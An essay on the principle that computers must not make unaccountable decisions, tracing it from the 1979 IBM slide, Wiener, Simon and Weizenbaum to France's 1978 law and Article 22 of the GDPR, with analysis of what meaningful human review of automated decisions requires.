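# The principle that machines must not make unaccountable decisions: its history and present state

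## What the principle says and what accountability requires

The principle that machines must not make unaccountable decisions is an idea in the ethics of computing. When an organisation lets software decide, for example, who gets a loan or who loses a benefit, the principle requires that some person be answerable for the result. Its best-known wording comes from a single page, apparently part of an internal IBM training in 1979. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) transcribes the page's only two sentences in *A computer can never be held accountable*: "A computer can never be held accountable" and "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision".

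### The argument and its missing premise

The word "therefore" promises an argument, but the two sentences do not quite make one. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can ever hold a computer accountable.
2. Whoever makes a management decision must be someone whom others can hold accountable for it.
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

The argument depends on an unstated premise, that decisions of a certain kind need a decider who can answer for them. Without that premise, the fact that a computer cannot be held accountable does not show that it must not make such decisions. A thermostat cannot be held accountable either, and nobody minds that it switches a boiler on.

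The page does not define a management decision. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, offers a useful distinction. In its examples, a shop's payment system that rejects a type of card only applies a rule that a person has already set, while a lettings platform that weighs someone's rental history, ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease makes a judgement about that person. By this distinction, a thermostat is like the payment system, because it only applies a rule that a person has set.

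The case for the missing premise is easiest to see from the perspective of the person a decision goes against. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Trystan Goetze uses the example of a loan application. An applicant turned down by a financial advisor can ask for reasons and, if they are bad, complain to the advisor's supervisor or a regulator. An applicant turned down by a program may get no reasons and have nobody obvious to complain to. Goetze adds that greater accuracy does not remove the problem, since even a very accurate system makes some errors and someone has to answer for them. Pointing out that machines often decide better than people therefore does not refute the principle.

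But this defence supports a weaker claim than line 2. The applicant lacks a person who answers for the decision, and it is not obvious that this person must also have made it. If the premise said only that every management decision must have *someone* whom others can hold accountable for it, line 3 would not follow. The premise would imply only that a computer must never make a management decision for which nobody answers, which leaves room for a great deal of automation.

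### What it takes to be accountable

People often use "accountable" as praise, meaning roughly open and fair. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can call somebody else to account. The principle that machines must not make unaccountable decisions requires accountability in this second sense.

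Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave accountability its standard definition in 2007. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

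Scholars have disputed that last element, and some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens insists on consequences because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. A sanction does not have to be imposed in a given case or be formal. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, went before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, but Bovens also counts the collapse of her public image and career as a consequence.

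Research on algorithms still uses this definition. *Accountability Capture* (2025) adopts it and concludes that any record can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. But a record does little by itself. Even a complete log of a lender's refusals is of little use if nobody has the standing to demand an explanation for them. Bovens makes the same point about transparency in general.

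A computer seems to meet part of this definition. A program can log what it did, and a present-day language model can reply to questions about it, so the informing and the questioning look possible. It is harder to see how a computer could have an obligation or face consequences. An engineer can retrain a faulty system or switch it off, but this is closer to what Bovens calls control, the power to direct conduct, which does not require any explanation or judgement. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes up the comparison. The bullet plays a causal part but intends nothing. Line 1 of the argument therefore seems sound for existing machines, but its "never" also covers future ones. Goetze, for one, denies moral agency only to the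 computer systems that exist today.

Accountability is also easy to confuse with related ideas. *Hart on Responsibility* sets out the four senses of "responsible" that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished: role, cause, liability and capacity. Only the causal sense clearly applies to a credit-scoring program. R. A. Duff, also a legal philosopher, gives plainer examples in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). If a running child knocks me into your vase, I help cause the breakage, but I am not morally responsible for it because I had no control over what happened. If I drive into your parked car, you may expect me to explain myself before either of us knows whether I was at fault. I owe you that explanation even if it turns out that I am blameless because I swerved to miss a boy in the road.

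Liability is the legal duty to pay or take punishment for harm, and it can fall on someone who decided nothing. Duff cites the English offence of being "found drunk in any highway", of which a person can be guilty even when police officers carried them there. An organisation can also meet its liability without being accountable, as when a bank compensates a customer but never explains why it turned them down.

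### Deciding and answering

To honour the principle, a person must either make the decision or answer for one that the machine made.

People often have to answer for decisions they did not make. Ministers answer to parliament for what civil servants did without their knowledge. Bovens calls this hierarchical accountability, in which the highest official takes the blame publicly and settles matters with subordinates internally. A forum can also hold the whole organisation accountable, which avoids having to work out which official did what. Cooper and colleagues note that the accountable actor may be someone who did not directly cause the harm, chosen for their ability to pay, their place in the hierarchy or their ability to explain what happened.

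*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many actions of their own choosing. Its example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, answering some and declining others. If she had to approve each one, the agent would be of little use to her. Instead she sets rules and limits beforehand, including when the agent must hand a matter back to her, and inspects the results afterwards. If the agent sends a bad reply that she never saw, she bears what the paper calls strict moral answerability, meaning that she must answer for the reply whether or not she was at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

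When the person who answers for a decision did not make it, scrutiny shifts from the decision to that person's own conduct. A bank director can explain why the bank trusted a scoring system and how the bank tested it, but the applicant wanted to know why the system turned *this* application down. If nobody at the bank can reconstruct that, the director can apologise and pay compensation but cannot fully account for the refusal. On the Blog of the APA, Goetze accepts the implication that people who run a system whose decisions they cannot explain should replace it.

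A second worry is fairness. Bovens concedes that blaming the person at the top can be out of proportion to what that person did. Sometimes no individual seems fairly to blame at all, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The car example partly answers this worry, since a person can owe an explanation without being guilty, but the answer is weaker when the penalties are heavy.

Conversely, a human decision can be unaccountable. Suppose a loan officer decides every case personally, but no customer, manager or regulator can question a refusal. The bank follows the wording of the 1979 page, but its customers are no better off than if a machine had decided.

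### What makes a review meaningful

Many organisations choose a middle course, in which the machine proposes a decision and a person checks it. Whether the person has decided anything depends on the quality of the check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document for organisations that use algorithms to decide about people, covers many factors, of which the most important are information, competence, time and authority.

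The reviewer needs information beyond the machine's output, and often beyond its input. An algorithm may flag an enormous sum as possible fraud where a person would see a misplaced comma. It may mark down an applicant for an empty address field when the address was left out because it is protected. A reviewer can hardly dispute a risk score of 0.5 without knowing what produced it or how other people score.

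A competent reviewer knows how to make the decision and roughly how the algorithm produces its result. In a field like medicine, there may be few people who know both, and the Dutch authority suggests that teams could then share the review.

The authority does not name a minimum time for reviewing a case, because that depends on what is at stake, but it warns against daily quotas. A few seconds is clearly too little. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which somebody looks at a case for three to five seconds (testimony on openparliament.ca).

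Authority means that the reviewer is allowed to overrule the machine and can do so in practice. The Dutch authority gives the example of a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to correct the system. The ICO also requires the review to happen before the decision takes effect, while the reviewer can still change it. It rejects spot checks because they leave the unselected cases unreviewed. If any of the four conditions is missing, the reviewer's approval is only a formality.

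A reviewer could have all four and still approve everything if nobody ever asks about the results. Bovens observes that officials adjust their conduct beforehand when they expect a bad verdict, so a reviewer who expects no verdict, and therefore no consequences, has less reason to look hard.

Consequences can also discourage reviewers from correcting a machine. When the Polish public employment services introduced a profiling algorithm, staff received a handbook stating that the system recorded every change they made. In the pilot, a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would "have to explain themselves". They rarely corrected a profile. In a sense the staff were accountable, but only for disagreeing with the algorithm. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concludes that organisations should not punish reviewers for honest mistakes, though wrong decisions should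 still have consequences. It adds that responsibility should never rest on the reviewer alone. It seems to follow that reviewers should have to explain a careless approval just as much as a careless override.

### One refused loan

Suppose a student applies for a small loan. She has almost no credit history, so the bank's scoring system rates her poorly. The bank has a special offer for students, but the application form has no field for student status, and she does not get the loan.

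In one version of the story, a clerk sees the score and decides whether to make the loan. The clerk reads the application, sees which factors lowered the score, telephones the student, and has the afternoon to decide and the power to lend anyway. All four conditions hold, and the score is decision support, which a person weighs in deciding. If the clerk still says no, the student can ask why and take the answer to a supervisor, who can reverse the decision or reprimand the clerk. The arrangement is fragile, because the information condition starts to fail if the clerk can't see which factors lowered the score. Even with that information, the clerk may find it hard to defend a hunch about a promising student against a precise number.

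In another version, the system produces a list of refusals and the clerk approves it. If the list has 300 names and the clerk has an hour, that leaves twelve seconds a name, which is too little time to review each case. The clerk also lacks information, since the list shows names and scores but not who is a student. The clerk may be a lending expert with twenty years' experience but has no chance to use that competence. The clerk has formal authority to strike a name off the list, but little authority in practice if doing so takes a written justification and leaving the name on takes none. Realistically, this is an automated decision, because nobody was in a position to change the outcome before it took effect. Yet the file contains a clerk's approval, so when the student complains, the bank can point to an employee who cannot explain the refusal.

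In the last version there is no clerk. The system rejects the application within seconds and sends a letter. With no reviewer, nobody can meet any of the four conditions. The ICO does not accept the system's designers as substitutes, because they finished their work long before the student applied. If the bank reviews her case only when she objects, she may get the loan, but the review comes after the decision. Read strictly, the 1979 page forbids this arrangement.

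Now suppose that a director of the same bank must explain each contested refusal to the customer and the regulator, can have the reasons for it reconstructed, and faces a penalty if those reasons are unsound. The machine still decides, but instead of only a letter and a customer service address, the student has someone to question who, unlike the clerk with the list, can give her an answer.

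## The IBM slide of 1979 and the earlier debate over machine decisions

A flood in 2019 destroyed the original page with the two sentences about computers and management, along with most of its owner's things, so nobody can now examine it. Willison traces the image to February 2017, when the Twitter user @bumblebike apparently first shared it online. The same user confirmed that it came from an internal IBM training in 1979. Jonty Wareing, who tried to find the source, reported that someone had found the page among their father's work documents. By December 2021 the owner was asking about it at a retirees' club, but almost nobody there was the right age to know.

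Wareing also wrote to IBM. Max Campbell, of the company's corporate archives, answered that several searches of the collection had not found the presentation. This is only weak evidence against the page's supposed origin, because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives. But the date and the link to IBM still rest on a photograph and the word of the person who posted it. Nobody has identified the author. Even if the page is what its owner believed, it shows what an instructor presented to a class rather than company policy.

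Later writers have made the line sound more official. On the Blog of the APA, Goetze describes a slide in an IBM presentation and cites a tweet as the source. On IBM's website, Bonderud, in *AI decision-making* (2025), credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". Bonderud gives no further citation, so the line's appearance there is not independent evidence that anyone at IBM wrote it. Bonderud also doesn't treat the line as a rule, and answers "Maybe" to the question of whether companies should use AI for management decisions.

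Text from another sheet shows through the paper in the photograph and gives a clue to what the author meant. *IBM*, a thread on the discussion forum Metabunk, quotes a transcription. The entries under the heading "The computer mandate" cover the computer's authority (whatever its social environment grants it), its responsibility (to perform as the programmer has directed) and its accountability ("none whatsoever"). Further lines describe mandates that have too little of each. The transcribers had to guess some of the words, but one line seems to describe a mandate with too little accountability as a "form of suicide".

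If they read it correctly, the page came from a lesson on delegation, which taught that a manager needs authority, responsibility and accountability together and that a computer can have only the first two. That would supply the premise missing from the two famous sentences. It would also suggest a different motive from that of a refused loan applicant, who wants somebody to answer to her. "Suicide" sounds like a warning to the organisation that gives the computer its mandate. One contributor to the thread rejects the conclusion anyway, arguing that whoever delegated their authority to the machine is certainly accountable.

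### Wiener's warnings

If the 1979 date is right, the slide's idea was not new. A French inquiry had considered decisions by computer in 1975, and Norbert Wiener had been writing about them since around 1950. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he had worked on the mathematics of prediction for anti-aircraft guns.

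In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener discusses a proposal by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed his earlier work. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would collect data on markets and opinion and work out the state's best move, as if politics were a game. Wiener feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such a machine to increase their control over everyone else. He thought the machine itself was far too crude to seize power.

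Wiener's argument about responsibility distinguishes machines that can learn from those that cannot. A machine that cannot learn is completely literal-minded, and he compares it to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants a father's wish for money through a payment for his son's death. He argues that people should not let such a machine decide their conduct unless they have examined the laws of its action and find its principles acceptable. This precaution is not enough for a machine that learns, since nothing obliges it to decide as its owners would have decided. In either case, someone who does not understand this and hands the problem to the machine will "cast his responsibility to the winds" and find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

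Wiener objects to people who transfer a choice between good and evil to a machine without "continuing to accept a full responsibility for that choice". He does not conclude that a machine must never decide, so his position differs slightly from the rule on the 1979 page. It is closer to the weaker premise that somebody must answer for the decision but need not have made it.

Wiener also thought that human beings could be parts of a machine. He wrote that when an organisation such as a bureau, army or corporation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood. This is a problem for anyone who thinks it is enough to have a human decide, because on this view a clerk who approves 300 loan refusals in an hour would be part of the machine.

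By 1964, when he published *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener had become more interested in why people want machines to decide. He describes a type of engineer and manager he calls the gadget worshiper. Such people admire machines partly for their speed and accuracy, but Wiener suspects they also want to avoid personal responsibility for decisions that are dangerous or could end in disaster. He admits that this motive is hard to establish in any concrete case. They can place the responsibility on chance, on superiors whose policies they cannot question, or on a device they do not fully understand but that has "a presumed objectivity".

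Most of Wiener's examples do not involve computers. Shipwrecked castaways draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Firing squads are given some blank cartridges so that each soldier can believe he did not kill anyone. Wiener expects the official who pushes the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way. These cases suggest that machines are only a new way to avoid responsibility, and that removing them would not by itself make anyone more accountable.

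He also noticed that a machine that replaces a subordinate never talks back, and will not give even "a questioning glance" if the manager's purposes are morally doubtful. The manager loses the small restraint that human subordinates can place on a decision even when they have no formal power to stop it.

Wiener put the point more bluntly in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview that U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, a few weeks before he died. He said there would be trouble if people let machines decide how people use machines, either because they worshipped the machine or because they were unwilling to make decisions, "whether you call it laziness or cowardice". When the interviewer asked whether military decisions now required computers, Wiener said yes and added that people could use them very unwisely.

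Wiener had no doubt that somebody was already considering whether a learning machine could decide when to push the nuclear "big button". A machine could learn war much as officers do, by playing war games, but someone would first have to give it a formal criterion for winning. If that criterion differed from what people really wanted, the computer might "win the war technically and destroy everything". There were no experts in atomic war, so no one had the experience to get the criterion right. Wiener instead wanted decision support, meaning systems that would show what would happen if someone pushed the button in many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it.

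### The case for computers as managers

Several leading management scholars looked forward to much of what Wiener feared. Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958. It was the first work to use the phrase "information technology", according to Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s*. They used the phrase to mean fast computers, mathematical methods for solving decision problems and, before long, programs that would simulate higher-order thinking. They expected this technology to do to middle managers what industrial engineering had done to factory workers. Specialists would take over the planning, many middle-management jobs would become routine and lose status, and top executives would regain control and have more time to innovate.

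*The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon, 1960) gave this expectation a theory. Herbert Simon, who worked on both organisations and artificial intelligence, distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions, which he regarded as the ends of a continuum. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and has a definite procedure, as with reordering office supplies or pricing an ordinary customer's order. "Program" here means any fixed procedure, so a clerk with a rule book also makes programmed decisions. A decision is non-programmed to the extent that it is new, unstructured and important, as when a company considers setting up in a country where it has never operated.

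A decision can move along the continuum once someone finds a procedure for it, so the distinction does not determine which decisions belong to people. Computers and mathematical methods were already taking over programmed decisions. For nonprogrammed ones managers relied on judgement and intuition, but Simon thought these could be explained. He believed that people solve unfamiliar problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that spare them from examining every possibility, and that a computer could use heuristics too. A program he had built with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, looked for an operation that would reduce it, and repeated the process until it reached the goal or got stuck. During the 1960s Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

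There is a good case for this view. If a procedure prices orders as well as a manager, and more consistently, reserving the job for the manager wastes time without helping customers. Simon's distinction also helps interpret the undefined phrase "management decision". If the 1979 instructor meant non-programmed decisions, the page would have left routine ones to the computer. But the line between the two would have shifted ever since, as programmers found procedures for decisions that once required a bank manager's discretion, such as judging a borrower.

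The forecasts came true slowly and unevenly. Haigh, a historian of computing, recounts that the "totally integrated" information systems enthusiasts first envisioned proved impossible to build, and that some enthusiasts were publicly retreating from the idea by the end of the 1960s. For about 25 years there was little evidence that computers had changed management as Leavitt and Whisler predicted, and later studies disagreed about whether information technology reduced or increased the number of middle managers. Simon's twenty years also passed without the machines he had predicted. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg began to question Simon's account of intuition in his 1977 *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"*. The delay did not refute the forecasts, however. Simon was describing what machines would be *able* to do, so a company could accept all of it and still require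 an executive to answer for the results.

IBM, which sold the computers, offered customers a gentler picture in its late-1960s slogan, "Machines should work. People should think." In *Motto Origin*, posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, mr_peter_morris (2025) points to advertisements with the phrase in magazines including *Business Week* and *Newsweek* that appear to date from 1967. The phrase is also the refrain of a short 1967 IBM film, which Ben Kafka examines in *Paperwork Explosion*. Jim Henson directed the film to promote an electric typewriter with a magnetic-tape memory. Office workers in it explain that machines should do the work because "that's what they're best at", and that people should do the thinking for the same reason.

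The motto therefore divides tasks by ability and does not address accountability. It presumably also reassured the managers who would order the machines. Kafka suggests that stressing "should" makes it less reassuring, because it then implies that machines often don't work and people seldom think. IBM had not always reserved thinking for people. *The origins of THINK*, the company's history of its older motto, explains that "Think" was both an instruction to employees and a description of what IBM's machines were useful for.

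### Weizenbaum and the decisions computers ought not to make

In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which argued that people should keep some decisions from computers even if computers could make them. He had come to this view partly through his work on ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out phrases in what the user typed and turning them into questions. It understood nothing, yet people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients, which appalled him.

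Weizenbaum was willing to suppose that computers would become very intelligent, but he argued that their intelligence would still be alien to human concerns, because people acquire theirs by having bodies, growing up among other people and needing them. A judge or a therapist draws on that shared life. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum called even asking the question "a monstrous obscenity". He thought the limits on the use of computers were a moral question that no demonstration of their abilities would settle.

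But the book also contains a more cautious argument. Weizenbaum wrote that since nobody at present knows how to make a computer wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Unlike the objection from human experience, this one would lapse if somebody learned how to make a computer wise.

Weizenbaum also worried about accountability. Many programmers had patched the largest systems over many years, until no one understood them, and he thought people were using such systems to escape blame. One of his examples came from the American bombing of Cambodia, which the government had kept secret from Congress. Officials had the Pentagon's computers turn true reports of the raids into false ones. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later complained that he had become a slave to the computers. Wiener had described nearly the same evasion twelve years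 earlier, but in this case people had instructed the machine to deceive and then blamed it.

McCarthy replied the same year in a hostile review called "An Unreasonable Book". He thought that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people, but he doubted that computer science was capable of it. He also complained that Weizenbaum condemned whole lines of research without saying clearly what was wrong with them, and that such vehement and vague moralising invites authoritarian abuse.

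His reply is strong where results can be checked, since it is hard to call a treatment an obscenity if the patients recover. It is weaker for judges. There is often no independent measure of the right sentence, so a court's authority depends partly on giving reasons that the parties can challenge and an appeal court can review. This argument defends human judges without appealing to a shared human life, but it would not exclude a computer whose rulings a human court adopted and had to justify.

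### Which objections survive better machines

Objections based on what machines cannot do are the most likely to become outdated as machines improve. "Literal-minded" was a fair description of the computers of 1950, but a current language model can often work out what someone meant from a badly worded request. IBM's motto has the same weakness, since it gives thinking to people only for as long as they are better at it. Wiener's point about learning machines is less vulnerable to progress, because even a very capable machine can decide differently from how its owners would wish, and greater capability may give that difference more serious consequences.

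A machine that is usually right makes a much better excuse than one that is often wrong, so the temptation Wiener described should grow. Yet relying on the machine also becomes more reasonable. If a system predicts defaults better than the bank's lending officers, an officer who overrules it on a hunch may be the irresponsible one. The charge of laziness or cowardice then applies mainly to people who never found out how reliable the machine was, or who point to it afterwards to avoid explaining themselves.

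Better performance cannot refute Weizenbaum's claim about human experience, because the claim does not depend on performance. For the same reason, the claim is hard to test and gives little guidance outside his chosen examples. Most people would let a computer run a payroll, and many would hesitate to let one sentence a criminal, but it is unclear whether a computer should decide a loan application or a welfare claim.

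The objection from accountability still holds if machines become more accurate, for the reason Goetze gave. Masley challenges it more directly in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, a reply to the 1979 line. Masley argues that people can monitor computers so thoroughly that doing the same to employees would be totalitarian, and can discard a computer for a trivial fault. To show the contrast, Masley imagines someone proposing to kill a colleague called Bill and replace him with a person half a second faster at each task.

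The comparison does show that owners have almost unlimited power over their machines, but Bovens calls such power control, and it gives the refused student no explanation. Masley's observation counts more against the owners. An employer can plausibly say that it did not know how a loan officer was reaching decisions, but a bank that could have logged and tested every decision its software made has much less of an excuse.

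## From France's 1978 law to Article 22 of the GDPR

France seems to have been the first country to restrict machine decisions by law, after a scandal about government files. In the early 1970s French officials were developing SAFARI, a project to give every person a single identifier across all public registers and files. In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* ran a headline that played on the acronym to suggest a hunt for the French, as Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté*. The prime minister then forbade government departments to link any more files without his permission, and in November a presidential decree gave a commission six months to propose safeguards.

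The report of the Commission informatique et libertés (1975) is usually called the Tricot report, after the commission's general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot. The commission found few cases in which computers had already harmed anyone's liberty. Some private agencies, for instance, offered to tell employers which workers to distrust, but did not yet keep their files on computers. The commission wanted rules anyway, because the number of computers in public administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974 and most safeguards would take time to work.

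The tenth chapter of the commission's report, on computing and democracy, discusses decisions made with planning models, on matters such as urban transport, river basins and new towns, rather than decisions about individuals. Specialists build such a model by expressing mathematically how the factors in a situation affect one another. Officials can then use the model to see, within minutes or hours, the consequences of an action they are considering. The commission thought the method valuable but recognized the objections that a model can leave out something important or give illusory precision to causes that nobody understands well. It observed that people often forget these objections in practice, because the specialists learn so much about the subject that they soon seem more competent than anyone else.

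The official who is really responsible usually cannot analyse the model, and has only common sense to set against its impressive and apparently scientific methods. Power therefore tends to pass to the people who built the model. If they have designed it to favour a particular result without telling the official, this transfer of power becomes an abuse. Wiener's gadget worshiper wants to be rid of responsibility, whereas the official in the Tricot report may be willing to take it and still be unable to exercise it.

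The commission had no French precedent for a remedy. It proposed that officials treat a model as one tool among others and never rely on its conclusions alone, and that the specialists disclose their data and reasoning without restriction. When a decision affected civil liberties, those in charge would also have to declare that they had used such a model and answer questions from experts appointed by a supervisory body. This last proposal comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, since the official would have to answer to a forum. The advice not to rely on a model alone is much weaker, because an outsider can hardly tell whether an official depended on the model or reached the same conclusion independently.

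### Article 2 and the word "alone"

The government's bill of August 1976 would have forbidden courts and public bodies to base a decision that assessed human conduct on automated processing alone. Parliament altered this considerably. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) gives the final text of the law, which dates from 6 January 1978. Its Article 2 contains two rules:

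- No court decision that involves assessing human conduct may be based on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality.
- No administrative or private decision that involves such an assessment may have such processing as its *only* basis.

The rule for courts forbids judges to consider a computer's personality profile even as one factor among many, so the ban includes decision support. Morocco and Senegal later adopted similar bans for their courts. But an administration or a company may use a profile as long as the decision also rests on something else. Parliament had brought private decisions under the law and tightened the rule for courts, but it had also limited both rules to processing that defines a profile or personality, a condition that was not in the 1976 bill.

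Jacques Thyraud explained the fears behind the bill in his 1977 report to the Senate, which Djeffal (2020) summarises in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. French legislators had noticed the use of "crime coefficients" in the United States and worried that decisions would lose their humane character. They accepted that human decisions are fallible too, but they feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where a computer would have to interpret the law. Parliament was legislating in advance, since all this was still a distant prospect in France.

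The word "alone" did little to prevent the flight that Thyraud described. A company that scored job applicants on their personality and automatically rejected everyone below a certain mark would break Article 2. But if a personnel officer initialled the list of rejections first, the company could claim that each decision had two bases, the score and the officer's judgement. Article 2 did not specify how much the officer's judgement had to contribute, or what the officer had to know about the applicants, so an officer who wanted to avoid responsibility could sign the list without reading it.

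Still, there was a good reason for the word. Without it, a bank could not have used a profile at all, even if an experienced clerk weighed it against everything else in the application. Parliament accepted that restriction for courts but declined to impose it on everyone.

The rule did have some effect on lenders. Kayser-Bril's *France* (2019) reports that the CNIL, the independent data protection authority created by the 1978 law, has prevented the full automation of credit scoring. In one ruling, the CNIL required companies to check by hand before adding anyone to a list of people who had not paid their debts. Whether this protected anyone would have depended on what information the checkers could see and whether they could keep a name off the list.

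Article 3 of the same law may have done more for accountability. It gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were used against them. This right also covered decisions that were not based on automated processing alone, so a job applicant could ask how the computer had reached its result even if a personnel officer had initialled the rejection. The law also gave people what Bovens calls a forum, the CNIL, which could receive complaints, inspect an organisation's systems, issue warnings and report offences to prosecutors.

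### From Paris to Brussels

Few other countries followed France's example for some years. Neither the early German data protection laws nor the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention contained a rule on automated decisions. In 1990 the European Commission proposed a data protection directive, a law that each member state would have to write into its own legislation. One clause was almost a translation of the French rule for administrations and companies. The Commission left out France's stricter rule for courts.

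The Commission's draft also changed the rule's wording. Under the French law, no decision could have such a basis, while the draft required member states to grant each person a *right* not to be subject to one. Lawyers were still arguing over the difference nearly thirty years later. The Commission explained that large institutions with detailed profiles of people could deprive them of any influence over decisions by deciding solely on the basis of their "data shadow".

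The Commission gave a different explanation in its amended proposal of 1992. It wrote that the output of increasingly sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". Wiener had made nearly the same point in 1964 when he wrote of a device with a presumed objectivity.

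This explanation does not fit the rule very well. The Commission was describing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which requires a person who looks at the output. Yet the draft covered only decisions "based solely on automatic processing". Read literally, it would have applied when a company removed the human decision-maker but not when the decision-maker stayed and deferred to the machine. Either the Commission chose the wrong word for the danger it had in mind, or it assumed that a decision is based solely on the machine whenever the person involved just defers to it. The regulators adopted something like the second interpretation in 2018.

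The negotiations also added exceptions to the rule. The European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions to which a person had consented. It also wanted to add a right, much like that in Article 3 of the French law, to challenge the information and arguments behind an unfavourable result. The Commission rejected consent as a ground but accepted automated decisions made in connection with a contract or under a law that contained safeguards. Governments reportedly disagreed about whether the directive should contain any such rule.

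Article 15 of the final 1995 Directive gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects or significantly affected them, if it rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. Because creditworthiness was included, the article clearly covered refused loans. It kept the exceptions for contracts and for laws with safeguards. One suitable safeguard was an arrangement that let people put their point of view, but nobody had to give them reasons.

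### The failed attempt to add "predominantly"

When the EU began to replace the directive in 2012, the Commission proposed keeping the word "solely". Parliament's 2014 text tried to close the gap by providing that profiling with legal or similarly significant effects "shall not be based solely or predominantly on automated processing". It would also have required a human assessment and an explanation of the resulting decision.

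This wording would probably have covered the clerk who approves 300 loan refusals in an hour, because the score predominates even if the clerk occasionally stops to consider a case. Djeffal considers it stricter than the French law. But "predominantly" is hard to apply. If a careful lending officer agrees with the scoring system in nineteen cases out of twenty, the system may predominate, or the two may have reached the same conclusions independently. A lender could not easily have known in advance whether its process met the test. A test based on what the reviewer can do, such as whether the officer could have lent anyway, is easier to apply than one that requires measuring how much the officer and the system each contributed to the outcome.

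Parliament, the Commission and the member states' governments dropped "predominantly" in their joint negotiations, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 returned to "solely".

### What Article 22 contains

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

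Commentators have disputed most of these words. Some want to limit "decision" to complex decisions, or to those that evaluate someone's personality. The 1995 Directive had required an evaluation of personal aspects, but Article 22 omits that phrase, and Djeffal reports the objection that interpreters should not read it back into clear wording. Restoring the requirement would limit Article 22 to profiling, whereas without it the article governs almost every important decision that a machine makes about a person.

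A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal position, as when an authority cancels a benefit. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Commentators disagree about whether a favourable decision can count as significant. The drafting history gives some support to the view that it can, since the Commission's 1992 text covered only decisions "adversely affecting" a person and the 1995 Directive dropped the phrase.

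The second paragraph allows automated decisions in three situations:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

Consent, which the Commission had rejected in 1992, was back among the exceptions. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the third paragraph requires it to give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. The fourth paragraph restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

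The list of safeguards doesn't include an explanation. The preamble mentions one, but it is not binding as the articles are, and scholars have argued about whether the regulation contains a right to an explanation. Djeffal thinks the answer depends on the system. If a tax authority explained how its software selects returns for a fraud check, people could learn to evade it, so independent oversight might protect taxpayers better. Djeffal reads Article 22 as a duty to design each system with whatever safeguards it needs. This reading asks more of organisations than a fixed list would, but leaves them to judge, at least initially, what is enough. A refused applicant would find it easier to enforce a definite right to be told the reasons.

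The word "solely" also means that involving a person in a decision can remove these safeguards. If someone really takes part before the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and neither does the right in its third paragraph to contest the decision. If software alone refused the student's loan, the bank must let her challenge the refusal and have a person review it. But if a clerk approved a list of refusals that included hers, the bank can argue that it owes her neither, although she keeps her general rights under the GDPR, such as the right to see her data. The French law of 1978 avoided this result by keeping the right to contest the computer's reasoning separate from the ban.

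### A prohibition or a right

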